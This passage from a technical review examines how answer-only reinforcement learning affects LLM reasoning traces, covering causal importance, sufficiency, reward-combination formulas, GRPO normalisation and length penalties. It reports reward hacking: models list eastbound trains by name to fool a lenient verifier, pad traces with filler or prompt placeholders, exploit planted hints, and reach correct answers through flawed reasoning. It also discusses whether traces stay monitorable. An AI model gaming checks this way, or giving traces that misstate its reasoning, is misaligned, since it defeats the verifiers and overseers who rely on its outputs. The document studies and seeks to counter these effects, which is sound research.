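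Neither measurement checks whether the reasoning is true. A clear argument for a wrong answer can score well on both if the model actually follows it.

### What happened on the 40 tasks

The tasks came from ReasoningGym, a collection of more than 100 generators of puzzles whose answers a program can check. Yu and colleagues mostly chose tasks that the untrained model solved some of the time, and trained on 20,000 examples of each task.

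Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1. Neither measure consistently rose or fell, and tasks that began with low scores rarely recovered. The rank correlation between a task's scores before and after training was 0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for sufficiency.

On some tasks, the model hardly used its reasoning to begin with, so "stopped using" is too strong. On eight tasks where the reasoning traces had especially little effect on the answer, their average causal importance was only about 0.1 at the start and fell to about 0.05. The answer reward gave the model no incentive to rely on its reasoning more.

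Reasoning collapse could leave the traces almost empty. When asked to solve a futoshiki, a puzzle about placing numbers in a grid, the trained Qwen model wrote one sentence saying roughly that the player needs to find the numbers. Llama-3.2-3B, a Meta model that Yu and colleagues trained in the same way, eventually filled its trace with "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its prompt.

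Yu and colleagues then trained new copies of the Qwen model to answer immediately, with no trace. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, these copies beat the reasoning models by about 5 percentage points on average. On tasks where at least one score had ended higher, the reasoning models did better by 18 points. The two scores therefore indicated which tasks benefited from reasoning.

This comparison is the strongest part of the study because it relies on plain accuracy. It also makes the collapse look less harmful, since if a model does just as well without a trace, it loses no accuracy by dropping the reasoning. However, people who wanted to read the trace to understand the answer can no longer do so.

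Both measures of reasoning quality, sufficiency and causal importance, reliably rose on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On tasks with smaller gains, sufficiency typically fell. Across all 40 tasks, gains in accuracy correlated with gains in sufficiency (0.57) but not significantly with gains in causal importance (0.17).

Model size made some difference. Most tasks ended with low scores when the model was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen. Sufficiency generally rose with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, though causal importance still ended near zero on some tasks. This fits the earlier result on causal reasoning problems, where only the larger model usually worked step by step.

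### A few worked examples first

Perhaps the model didn't reason on these tasks because it didn't know how. To test this, Yu and colleagues took eight tasks with idle traces, such as rotating a matrix or solving a small sudoku, and had a stronger model, OpenAI's o3-mini, solve them and explain each step as if teaching a student. Before reinforcement learning, they trained Qwen2.5-3B to imitate these explanations, leaving out the final answers so that it would learn a method.

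| Expert traces | Causal importance after GRPO | Sufficiency after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Two expert traces were enough to stop the collapse. Accuracy levelled off at about 0.3 without any traces and reached roughly 0.5 to 0.63 with the larger sets. So reasoning could help on these tasks, but the untrained model's reasoning wasn't good enough for the answer reward to reinforce.

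The content of the examples probably matters more than their layout. Yu and colleagues' examples supplied a method as well as a layout. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports an experiment with examples that taught only layout. Researchers trained a model with GRPO alone on 7,473 grade-school word problems and got badly formatted traces, so they then taught it the layout with 50 examples. After 5,000 more steps of GRPO, its traces had a coherent structure but flawed logic, which the researchers wanted for a study of reasoning errors.

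### Rewarding the two scores

Expert traces need an expert. Yu and colleagues also tried adding either score to the answer reward during GRPO:

$$R=r_{\text{answer}}+\alpha\,\text{SR}\qquad\text{or}\qquad R=r_{\text{answer}}+\beta\,\text{CIR}$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the weights of the added terms ($\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty). Computing CIR at every token would be slow, so they cut each trace at only ten evenly spaced points. For sufficiency, they sampled four responses per prompt instead of eight to make fewer calls to the verifier.

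A weight of 1.0 worked best for both. This is a heavy weight because a sufficient trace earns as much as a correct answer. For example, a group might contain four responses: a correct answer with a sufficient trace, a correct answer with a vague trace, a wrong answer with a sufficient trace, and a wrong answer with an insufficient trace. Their rewards are 2, 1, 1 and 0, which GRPO turns into advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. GRPO therefore neither reinforces the correct answer with a vague trace nor penalizes the wrong answer with a sufficient one.

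Even so, final accuracy stayed close to that of answer-only training. Three more runs with causal importance weighted at 0.8 gave the same result, although the answer-only model learned faster at first. Yu and colleagues didn't repeat the sufficiency runs, because the verifier was too expensive.

Training on either score raised it and generally raised the other as well. The rise in the other score is better evidence that the traces had changed in substance, since training on a score usually raises that score. An AI judge also found concrete steps and explicit calculations more often.

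A model could inflate its sufficiency score by copying the question into its trace, because the verifier would then have the question in both conditions and give the same answer twice. Yu and colleagues rescored the traces with a stricter version of sufficiency, SR−, which also deletes any paraphrase of the question. The gains remained, so copying doesn't explain them. The stricter check doesn't cover causal importance, which a model could raise by delaying the decisive step until late in the trace.

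More concrete traces were not always correct. In one sample, the sufficiency-trained model had to do arithmetic on hexadecimal numbers. In its trace, it worked through a shift, a multiplication and a sum, then gave an answer unrelated to the sum.

The added rewards also did not reliably raise accuracy on tasks where the untrained model scored near zero. Yu and colleagues suggest that these rewards change how a model uses and presents its reasoning but provide no new information about the task. Expert traces do provide that information, so they are the better choice when a model lacks a workable method.

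### Flawed reasoning on hard problems

Models left their reasoning unused on some problems they could solve without it. Harder problems may not prevent this, since two other studies found the worst behavior on hard problems.

*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (Chen, He and Zhao, 2026) examines hard mathematics problems, defined as those a model initially solved less than 10% of the time. It calls a hard problem unlearnable if the model produced at least one correct answer during training but still solved it less than 10% of the time at the end. To reduce noise, the paper counts only problems that met this definition in three separate GRPO runs. These made up 30.2% of the hard problems for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 21.9% for Llama-3.2-3B and 16.7% for Qwen2.5-3B.

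Chen, He and Zhao then had GPT-5-mini grade the reasoning in responses with correct answers, on a scale from 0 to 5. The smallest model's reasoning was best on easy problems and worst on unlearnable ones. During training, its reasoning improved a good deal on the hard problems it learned but not much on the unlearnable ones, so the gap between the two widened.

One of these responses concerns the volume of a region where no coordinate can be negative. The trace describes the region as a flat square, gives two of its corners negative coordinates, calculates an area of 256, and multiplies by one-eighth without explanation to get 32. That is the correct volume, so an answer checker would give the response full marks.

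More correct samples didn't solve the problem. Chen, He and Zhao guaranteed one correct response in every group of eight, reusing old ones when necessary, and in another run raised the group size to 64. Loosening the clipping, removing the KL penalty, teaching the easier problems first, and adding similar problems and subproblems also made little difference. Training the model to imitate a larger model's correct solutions didn't help much either, which is a little surprising because Yu and colleagues had succeeded with expert traces. One likely reason is that the same method solves every matrix puzzle of a given type, while a method for one competition problem may be useless for the next.

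Chen, He and Zhao argue that some problems are unlearnable because of how the model represents them internally. They found that correct responses to these problems push the parameters in directions unlike those for other problems, so learning from the other problems doesn't transfer. This evidence is correlational, and their experiments cover only small models and mathematics.

In the other study, the shortcut was in the answer itself. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) gave models descriptions of trains and asked for a rule that explained which ones went east. A proper answer would be, for example, that a train goes east if it has a red car. Some models instead listed the eastbound trains by name, and a checker that only tests the rule on the given trains accepts such a list.

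To catch this, Helff and colleagues retest the same answer after renaming all the trains. A rule about red cars still works, but a list of the old names doesn't. Across all the models, they found 40 shortcuts in the ten easier levels of the benchmark and 458 in the ten harder ones. The trend is clear, but one small model, GPT-5 nano, produced nearly three-quarters of the shortcuts.

Longer training may also have contributed. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3, an open model, took no shortcuts in 1,000 tasks, while OLMo-3.1, which had more reinforcement learning with the same set-up, took 13. Stronger evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, one with the lenient checker and one with the renaming test. With the lenient checker, the scores on the two tests separated at around step 250, and the gap was about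 3.5 points out of a possible 10 by step 500. There was almost no gap when the renaming test was the reward.

These shortcuts don't show that the models stopped reasoning. When Helff and colleagues let GPT-5 mini reason for longer, its shortcuts rose from 0 at the low setting to 32 at medium and 84 at high. The extra reasoning may have helped it find the loophole. A better checker removed the shortcuts without any reward for the reasoning trace, although the evidence comes from one type of puzzle.

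### The case that answer-only training improves reasoning

Wen and colleagues argue that answer rewards favor sound reasoning without measuring it. Let $s$ be the share of a model's traces that are sound. Let $a$ be the probability of a correct answer after a sound trace, and $b$ the probability after a flawed one. For large groups of responses, the average advantages in GRPO are

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{A}\mid\text{sound}]=\frac{(1-s)(a-b)}{\sigma},\qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat{A}\mid\text{flawed}]=-\frac{s(a-b)}{\sigma}$$

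where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as $a$ is greater than $b$, sound traces have a positive advantage on average and flawed ones a negative advantage. Wen and colleagues conclude that training will make sound reasoning steadily more common.

The size of the effect depends on the gap between $a$ and $b$. If 30% of traces are sound, and sound traces lead to a correct answer 90% of the time and flawed ones 20% of the time, the average advantages are about 1.00 and −0.43. On an easier task, where the figures are 99% and 95%, the advantages shrink to about 0.15 and −0.06. These are averages, and an individual flawed trace that happens to reach the right answer still gets a positive advantage. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training can reinforce false habits from pretraining when they give correct answers.

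One study changed the usual pass@k measure so that a response counts only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged each response's reasoning three times. The study compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning on answers. On ordinary pass@k, the original model catches up with enough attempts. On the stricter measure, the trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for up to 1,024 attempts.

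The advantage was less apparent on two easier mathematics benchmarks and absent on a set with many physics problems. The judge also counts missing steps as errors, so part of the improvement may come from writing out more steps.

Wen and colleagues also repeated the training to see when the improvement appeared. The share of correct answers accompanied by sound reasoning began to rise almost at once and kept rising slowly. After 180 steps, the model answered nearly all the easier training questions correctly, but a substantial fraction of its responses to them still contained flawed reasoning.

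### How task and metric could explain the disagreement

Wen and colleagues' formula suggests that their conclusion should fail when the model would give the same answer whatever its trace contained. In that case $a$ and $b$ are equal, and the answer reward does not favor one trace over another. This is roughly what happens when causal importance is zero, and it was nearly zero on many of Yu and colleagues' puzzles.

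On very hard problems, $s$ may be close to zero. Nearly all the correct answers then come from flawed traces, and a single lucky success in a group of eight gets an advantage of 2.65. The problem is worse in the train puzzles when the checker is lenient. Trying to find the rule often fails on the hard levels, while listing every eastbound train always passes, so training favors the shortcut.

Answer rewards should improve reasoning most on problems between these extremes, where the model needs its trace and sometimes gets it right. For example, when Yu and colleagues trained on the hardest level of MATH, accuracy rose from 0.11 to 0.56, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. This explanation fits the results, but none of these studies reports $a$ and $b$ directly, so it still needs a test.

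Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, also found evidence that the difficulty of the training problems matters. They measured how well another model could tell from the trace whether a planted hint had influenced the answer. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.39 on average after answer-based training on easy mathematics problems, 0.36 after training on medium ones and 0.21 after training on hard ones. Most of the improvement came in the first 300 steps, and better accuracy didn't guarantee a better score.

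The choice of metric matters as much as the choice of task. In their MATH experiment, Yu and colleagues print a trace from the end of training to show how much more detailed the reasoning had become. The problem asks for the area between two V-shaped lines. The correct region is a square of area 4.5, but the trace describes a triangle with the wrong corners that happens to have the same area. Wen and colleagues' judge should reject this trace, but it could still score high on both causal importance and sufficiency.

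Measures that sound alike can rank models differently. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of its reasoning traces, and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did so in 54.3%. But when Jia and colleagues measured how much the answer changed if the model could no longer see its trace, the DeepSeek model appeared to depend more on its reasoning. Yu and colleagues' measure of causal importance closely resembles this second measure, so it needs support from other evidence, such as their comparison with models trained to answer directly.

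Some evidence suggests that early commitment to an answer is a sign of a shortcut. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems in which the question's index number was secretly the answer. They labelled a response a shortcut if the model got the problem right with that hint and wrong without it. A measure of how early the model settled on an answer ranked a random shortcut above a random non-shortcut response 87% of the time for mathematics problems and 77% of the time for programming problems.

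Such a measure can still fail, depending on which answer it tracks. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used a faulty checker that accepted any multiple of five. When they tracked the model's confidence in the correct answer, the ranking was right only 10% of the time, far worse than chance, because the shortcut led to other answers. Causal importance avoids this mistake by tracking the answer the model gave.

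## How is a reasoning term combined with the answer reward?

Yu and colleagues added their trace scores to the answer reward. A designer can also reward the trace only when the answer is correct, multiply the two scores, or cancel the answer reward when the trace is bad. The choice determines how much reward a model gets for good reasoning that ends in a wrong answer, and for a correct answer with poor reasoning.

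### Four formulas

Let $r$ be the answer reward (0 or 1), $q$ the score of the reasoning trace (from 0 to 1), and $\lambda$ the weight of the trace term.

| Form | Total reward | Correct answer, $q=0$ | Wrong answer, $q=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | $r+\lambda q$ | 1 | $\lambda$ |
| Gated | $r+\lambda rq$ | 1 | 0 |
| Multiplicative | $rq$ | 0 | 0 |
| Override | $r$ if $q\geq\tau$, otherwise $c$ | $c$ | 0 |

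In the override form, $\tau$ is a pass mark and $c$ is a fixed value such as 0 or −1. Some papers write the gated form as $r(1+\lambda q)$ and call it multiplicative, but the formula is the same. If wrong answers earn −1 instead of 0, this form penalizes a wrong answer more when its reasoning is better.

The additive form can teach a model even when all its answers are wrong. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on one AIME problem, which it initially solved 3.9% of the time. Training with only the answer reward raised this to 10.2%, while adding partial credit from an AI judge for reaching any of five intermediate results raised it to 92.2%. This is a favorable case, because the researchers designed the partial credit for this one problem and both trained and tested the model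 on it.

The drawback is that a model can earn the additive bonus without trying to get the answer right. Suppose an attempt to solve a hard problem succeeds 10% of the time and its trace scores 0.5, while a polished essay that never reaches the answer scores 1. With $\lambda$ at 0.3, the attempt earns 0.25 on average and the essay earns 0.30. In the gated form, the attempt earns 0.115 on average and the essay earns 0.

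Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model*, tested the gate directly. They trained a small model to give each trace a conciseness score $c_i$, and used it in the reward

$$R_i=r_i\left[1+\alpha\,c_i\,(s+d)\right]$$

where $\alpha$ is a weight, $s$ falls from 1 to about 0.37 over training, and $d$ rises from 1 to about 2.72 with the share of correct answers in the group. When they replaced the gate with a weighted sum, the answer reward on validation problems fell by 9.8%. The full method raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 39.3% with plain GRPO to 42.5%, and shortened its responses by about a fifth.

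Two additive length rewards from earlier work shortened the responses more but lowered accuracy to 33.7% and 35.9%. One of them replaces the ordinary length score with a fixed value when a response reaches the length limit, and a Llama model trained with it ended up writing about nine tokens per response. Wang and colleagues also try to prove that the gate makes updates less noisy, but their proof relies on a negative weight for conciseness, while the method uses a positive one. The comparison with the weighted sum is better evidence for the gate.

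### How large the weight must be

In the two-strategy example with mostly easy tasks, the shortcut was right 90.75% of the time and reasoning 88.5%. Suppose a scorer gives reasoning a quality of 1 and the shortcut a quality of $f$. With a gated bonus, reasoning earns more on average when

$$0.885\,(1+\lambda)>0.9075\,(1+\lambda f),\qquad\text{that is, when } \lambda>\frac{0.0225}{0.885-0.9075f}$$

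If the shortcut scores 0, a weight just above 0.025 is enough. If the model pads the shortcut with filler that the scorer rates at 0.8, the weight must exceed about 0.14. If the filler scores above about 0.975, no weight works, because the shortcut is right more often and so earns the bonus more often.

The additive form has no such limit. Its weight must exceed $0.0225/(1-f)$, which is 0.0225 for a bare shortcut and 0.11 for filler rated at 0.8. For filler rated at 0.99, the weight must be above 2.25, but the trace would then count more than twice as much as the answer, and the polished essay would easily outscore the honest attempt.

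The multiplicative form has no weight to set, and it gives reasoning the higher reward whenever the filler scores below 0.975. With an override, the result depends on the pass mark. If the pass mark is 0.9, filler rated at 0.8 gets no reward, but filler rated at 0.95 passes and the shortcut again gets the higher reward. So in every form except the additive one, a good enough imitation of reasoning makes the trace term ineffective, and raising the weight doesn't help.

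### How GRPO cancels the weight

These thresholds compare average rewards, but GRPO standardizes rewards within each group. That is why a bonus of 0.01 could set the whole direction of the update in the earlier all-correct group. In any such group, response $i$ earns $1+\lambda q_i$ in both the additive and the gated form. The mean is $1+\lambda\bar q$, where $\bar q$ is the group's average trace score, and the standard deviation is $\lambda s_q$, where $s_q$ is the standard deviation of the trace scores. The advantage is therefore

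$$\hat A_i=\frac{(1+\lambda q_i)-(1+\lambda\bar q)}{\lambda s_q}=\frac{q_i-\bar q}{s_q}$$

and $\lambda$ has disappeared. Take four traces with a quality of 0.9 and four with 0.5. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the rewards are 1.09 and 1.05. With $\lambda$ at 0.01, they are 1.009 and 1.005. In both cases the better traces get an advantage of +1 and the others −1.

Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, derive the same result for their own gated reward. They include the constant, one millionth in their case, that programmers add to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. This constant makes the weight matter when it is very small, but in the example $\lambda$ would have to fall to 0.000005 before the advantages halved.

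The weight $\lambda$ matters again when even one answer is wrong. If one of the traces with a quality of 0.5 ends in a wrong answer and the bonus is gated, the gap between the good and the mediocre correct traces shrinks from 2 to about 0.11 when $\lambda$ is 0.1, and to about 0.012 when $\lambda$ is 0.01. The trace term therefore has the most influence on prompts the model has already mastered, and its influence grows as training goes well.

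The same cancellation affects any multiplier that a whole group shares, as *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out for a different reward. In the formula by Wang and colleagues, the group shares the factors for training progress and difficulty. When all of a group's answers are correct, $\alpha(s+d)$ cancels, so the schedule meant to relax the pressure for conciseness late in training has no effect on that group.

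It also means the thresholds in the two-strategy example no longer hold. Suppose the model uses each strategy half the time, GRPO draws groups of eight, and the gated bonus is far below 0.025. On easy tasks, about 54% of groups are all correct, and in those the bonus alone sets the direction of the update. If the scorer always ranks reasoning above the shortcut, these groups push the model toward reasoning about eight times as strongly as the other groups push it toward the shortcut, so almost any weight could work. But if the scorer consistently rates the filler slightly above real reasoning, these groups push toward the shortcut instead, strongly enough to outweigh the answer reward even when half the tasks are hard.

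Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) show in *CONCUR* that a correct response can score lower than a wrong one in another group. They used GDPO, a relative of GRPO that standardizes each part of the reward separately before adding them. In a group of eight correct responses, one whose length score is 0.01 below the rest gets a total of −2.47. In a group with four correct and four wrong responses, each wrong one gets only −1.87.

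In one experiment, three models were trained on a mixture of mathematics, programming, instruction following and writing. The reward included gated terms for staying near a reference length and, on writing tasks, for quality. Removing all the gated terms raised mathematics scores by more than seven points on every model and lowered writing scores by more than four. Halving their weight produced much less of the mathematics gain, as expected if the weight hardly matters in groups where every answer is correct.

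Their remedy for mathematics is to give all the correct responses in a group the same length score. This raised mathematics scores at least 6.3 points above GDPO's, and writing scores stayed higher than GDPO's too. The same approach would work poorly for a quality term, though, because a correct answer reached by luck would get the same quality score as one reached by sound reasoning.

It is less clear whether the extra signal in unanimous groups helps. Gwak and Ritter trained a small Qwen model on 30 competition problems, rewarding agreement with the majority of its own answers instead of using a checker. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 25.5% with no trace term, 26.0% with random trace scores, and 27.6% with scores that measured how the model's uncertainty varied over the response. The random scores did little harm, at least over two passes through the problems. But the confidence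 intervals for the gains from the uncertainty scores include zero, so the experiment doesn't establish that the content of the score mattered.

### Training without the division

A variant called Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, and *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) isolates this as its difference from GRPO. Because Dr. GRPO only subtracts the mean, the designer's choice of $\lambda$ again affects the size of the advantages. The eight correct traces in the example get advantages of ±0.02 when $\lambda$ is 0.1 and ±0.002 when it is 0.01.

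Removing the division also helps with noise. If a scorer rates two equally good traces 0.81 and 0.80, standardizing can turn that meaningless difference into a full-sized update. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the noise in GRPO's updates that grows as reward variance shrinks. In experiments with a learned reward model, *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved both the quality and variety of responses. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) recommends subtracting only the mean when a designer must add a shaping term and the task reward varies little within groups.

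This doesn't stop a harmful trace term from lowering performance. In the experiments by Leng and colleagues, GRPO without the division still scored more than six points lower in mathematics than the run with no gated terms. Correct responses were still scored against each other on length, so the length reward itself probably caused part of the drop.

PPO avoids the problem in another way. Once its value model has learned that a prompt earns about $1+0.7\lambda$ on average, a trace with a quality of 0.9 gets a final advantage of about $0.2\lambda$, which is again 0.02 or 0.002. Many PPO programs also standardize advantages, but over a whole batch of prompts, and the prompts that the model sometimes fails keep the standard deviation large. If the model solved nearly every prompt in the batch, standardizing would amplify small trace differences here too. At a very low weight, errors in the value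 model could also easily obscure a difference of 0.002.

### The Netflix experiment

In *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared ungated and gated rewards for length on four yes/no tasks from Netflix's recommendation service. A model had to judge whether a user's query was sensitive, whether a generated response met the sensitivity rules, whether a response's text addressed the query, and whether its recommended title addressed the query. Human annotators supplied the correct labels.

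The score was macro-F1, which averages F1, a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, over the two labels. A perfect score is 1. Reasoning did not clearly help on these tasks. A leading commercial model scored 0.901 on query sensitivity when it answered directly and 0.887 when it reasoned first. Reasoning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on that task from 0.748 to 0.805 but lowered its score on response sensitivity.

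Dong and colleagues then trained the Qwen model with GRPO, rewarding only the label. After about 70 steps its responses became sharply shorter, which they call reasoning collapse. On query sensitivity, the average length fell from about 300 tokens to 170, and the score fell to 0.749. Performance also fell on two of the other three tasks. A Mistral model of the same size improved on all four tasks under the same training, so the subjective tasks alone can't explain the decline.

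Their explanation is that the model learned to guess because guessing earned as much reward with far fewer tokens. But the reward did not penalize longer responses, so guessing must also have scored slightly better during training, or something else in the algorithm must have favored short responses. Dr. GRPO, which removes one known length bias as well as the division, did hardly any better, at 0.758.

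They tried three ways to keep the traces long:

| Reward for the Qwen model | F1, query sensitivity | Tokens | F1, recommended title |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.805 | 300 | 0.539 |
| Answer only | 0.749 | 170 | 0.519 |
| Plus an unlimited length bonus | 0.210 | 8,192 | 0.185 |
| Plus a charge for falling short of a target | 0.760 | 990 | 0.525 |
| Plus a gated length bonus | 0.851 | 980 | 0.572 |

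The unlimited bonus grew with every token. The model wrote repetitive nonsense until it hit the limit of 8,192 tokens. The next version charged responses for each token by which they fell short of a target length $L^*$, whether or not the answer was correct:

$$R=r+\lambda\min(0,\,L-L^*)$$

Here $L$ is the length of the response. The model duly wrote almost 1,000 tokens, but they were coherent filler followed by a guess. The gated version was

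$$R=\begin{cases}r+\lambda L & \text{if } r=1 \text{ and } L<L^*\\ r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

with $\lambda$ at 0.0002 and a target of 1,000 tokens. Dong and colleagues call this a length-penalized method, but in effect it is a bonus for longer correct traces. A correct answer after 500 tokens earns 1.1, and one after 999 tokens earns almost 1.2. At exactly 1,000 tokens the bonus disappears and the reward drops back to 1.

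With the same weight, the target and the gated bonus give identical advantages in any group where all the answers are correct and below the target length, because the two rewards differ there by a constant. The gap between 0.760 and 0.851 must therefore come from groups with wrong answers or from responses at the target length. When every answer in a group is wrong, the gated bonus gives them all the same reward, so their advantages are zero. The target penalty still varies with length, and GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so even small differences in length give longer wrong answers large advantages. This is a plausible source of the filler.

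However, the gate doesn't check that a model uses its reasoning. A model that writes 900 tokens of filler and then guesses correctly gets the same bonus as one that reasons for 900 tokens. The higher F1 suggests that the longer traces contained something useful, but Dong and colleagues left for later work the question of whether they reflected the model's actual reasoning. They also don't report the score of a model trained to answer directly, which would show whether reasoning was needed. The results for length rewards cover one model on two tasks with private data.

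In a separate test, a commercial model judged one of the sensitivity tasks under 1,500 different personas, with scores ranging from 0.416 to 0.792. The argument in a reasoning trace can evidently matter a great deal, and a length bonus doesn't directly influence that argument.

### Charging wrong answers for their length

Designers who want shorter traces often subtract a little reward for every token, including the tokens of wrong answers. If all the answers in a group are wrong, the reward for a response of length $\ell_i$ is $-\beta\ell_i$, and GRPO's advantage becomes

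$$\hat A_i=\frac{\bar\ell-\ell_i}{s_\ell}$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the average length in the group and $s_\ell$ its standard deviation. The weight $\beta$ cancels, as $\lambda$ did before. Groups in which every answer is wrong come mostly from hard problems, so the model gets a full-strength push to write less on the problems where it may need to write more. If shorter attempts then fail more often, there are more such groups, and the pressure grows.

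Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, blame this mechanism for a collapse in which a model's responses become too short to solve problems. The problem is that the pressure to shorten responses doesn't weaken as the lengths in a group become more alike. In the paper's example with two responses, the advantages are always +1 and −1, so responses of 999 and 1,001 tokens produce advantages as large as responses of 500 and 1,500. This contradicts the paper's claim that the advantages grow without limit as the lengths become more alike.

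Qwen3-1.7B was trained on mathematics problems for 1,200 steps with different rewards and tested on 500 problems from MATH. Before this training, the model answered 88.8% of the problems correctly and used 5,553 tokens on average. With a reward that penalized the length of every response, right or wrong, its accuracy was still 86.8% after 400 steps but fell to 68.0% by the end, when it used an average of 561 tokens.

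Giving the brevity bonus only to correct answers reduced the risk of collapse but did not eliminate it. One run ended at 84.4% with 2,255 tokens, while another, which differed only in its random starting conditions, collapsed to 59.6% and 591 tokens. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards can explain this too. When every answer in a group is correct, the rewards differ only by length, and the division magnifies even trivial differences.

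Lee and colleagues' strongest-looking evidence is weaker than it seems. They kept the brevity bonus and added a small term for wrong answers, with $\beta$ at 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10, and all three runs collapsed. But their formula for that term is

$$-\beta\left(1-\frac{\ell}{L_{\max}}\right)$$

where $L_{\max}$ is the maximum length. This is closest to zero for the longest responses, so a long wrong answer earned more than a short one. If the training code matched the formula, a charge on long wrong answers can't have caused these collapses. The run that charged every response did contain such a charge, but it also charged correct answers for their length. The algebra gives a good reason to avoid length penalties on wrong answers, while the experiments don't isolate their effect.

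ACOER (Adaptive Correct-Only Efficiency Reward) gives a brevity bonus only to correct answers. It measures brevity against a moving budget based on the recent lengths of correct responses, and lowers the weight of the bonus when accuracy falls. Training with ACOER ended at 88.4% accuracy and 2,134 tokens per response, which is about the original accuracy at well under half the original length. The adjustable weight cancels out in groups where every answer is correct, so it can't protect those groups. Any added stability must come from the moving budget or from groups that mix correct and incorrect answers.

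### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

There is one kind of extra reward that can't make a worse policy optimal. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999 for potential-based shaping, and *TACO* (2026) restates their theorem. The designer picks a function $\Phi$, called the potential, that scores how promising a partial response is. At each step from one state $s_t$ to the next, the program adds

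$$F_t=\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

to the reward, where $\gamma$ is the same discount as in the task itself. If the potential at the end of the response is zero and $\gamma$ is 1, the intermediate terms cancel and the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$. That depends only on the prompt.

Suppose the potential is 0.6 at the start of the problem about twelve pens. A response that finds the four groups raises it to 0.9, gaining 0.3, then loses 0.9 when the potential drops to zero at the end. A response that starts with the pointless subtraction lowers it to 0.3, losing 0.3, then loses another 0.3 at the end. Both total −0.6, so the useful step gets credit early without giving its response an overall advantage. This holds even if the potential is inaccurate, although *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) stresses that it must be zero at the end.

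Most trace terms break that condition on purpose because they reward the quality of the finished trace. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) presents a reward for reasoning quality as potential-based shaping. When its step rewards are added up, the intermediate terms cancel, but the score of the complete trace remains, so the guarantee doesn't apply. A correct response with a quality of 0.9 still earns more than one with 0.5.

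Other trace terms fail in different ways. A bonus for each good step can reward a model for adding steps, and even a one-time bonus may change which response is best, as *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) explains. *SHAPE* (2026) starts from a potential but makes the discount depend on length to discourage long-winded reasoning, so the total no longer has to cancel. By contrast, *Length Value Model* (2026) describes how to use predicted length as a true potential. The resulting reward gives earlier feedback about length but does not itself reward short responses.

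The effect of potential-based shaping also depends on the algorithm. In GRPO with one score per response, correct shaping adds the same constant to every response to a prompt, and subtracting the group's mean removes it, so the shaping has no effect. Shaping can have an effect if each step gets its own advantage, but standardizing those advantages changes the rewards again. For this reason, *TACO*, which uses a reward of this form with GRPO, doesn't claim the full guarantee. In PPO, shaping can help while the value model is inaccurate. Once the value model has learned to subtract $\Phi$ from its estimates, every advantage is the same as without shaping.

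*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) recommends that designers who use a language model to shape rewards either use potential-based shaping or justify departing from it. Preventing shortcuts justifies a departure. In the two-strategy example, the shortcut would still earn more than reasoning under potential-based shaping, 0.9075 compared with 0.885, however well the potential measured reasoning. A trace term can make reasoning the better strategy only by changing which responses earn the most. No theorem then guarantees that these will still be the right responses if the scorer gives higher scores to the wrong ones.

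## What do penalties on length, format and language do?

Reward terms for length, format and language are the simplest ones that score a reasoning trace, because a program can compute them by counting tokens, repeated phrases, tags or words in a given language. Developers usually added them to keep training from breaking down, make responses cheaper or make traces readable, rather than to prevent overfitting. These aims can conflict, and some developers reward long traces while others penalize them.

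### Keeping training from breaking down

Ye, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I*, suspected that PPO's KL penalty on every token could keep a model from learning to reason at length. In expectation, an extra token can add to the total penalty but can't reduce it, because a KL divergence is never negative. To compensate, Ye and colleagues gave longer responses a higher "exploration reward", whether or not the answer was correct:

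$$R=0.8\,r_{\text{answer}}+0.2\left(-\frac{C}{T}\right)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $C$ is a positive constant. If $C$ is 500 (an invented value), a response gains 0.1 by growing from 500 tokens to 1,000, but only 0.05 by growing from 1,000 to 2,000. It can never gain more than 0.2 over the 500-token version, whereas the Netflix bonus that ended in 8,192 tokens of nonsense had no limit.

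The KL penalty, by contrast, keeps growing with length. If the average divergence per token is $d$, the gain from one more token equals its cost at

$$T^*=\sqrt{\frac{0.2\,C}{\beta d}}$$

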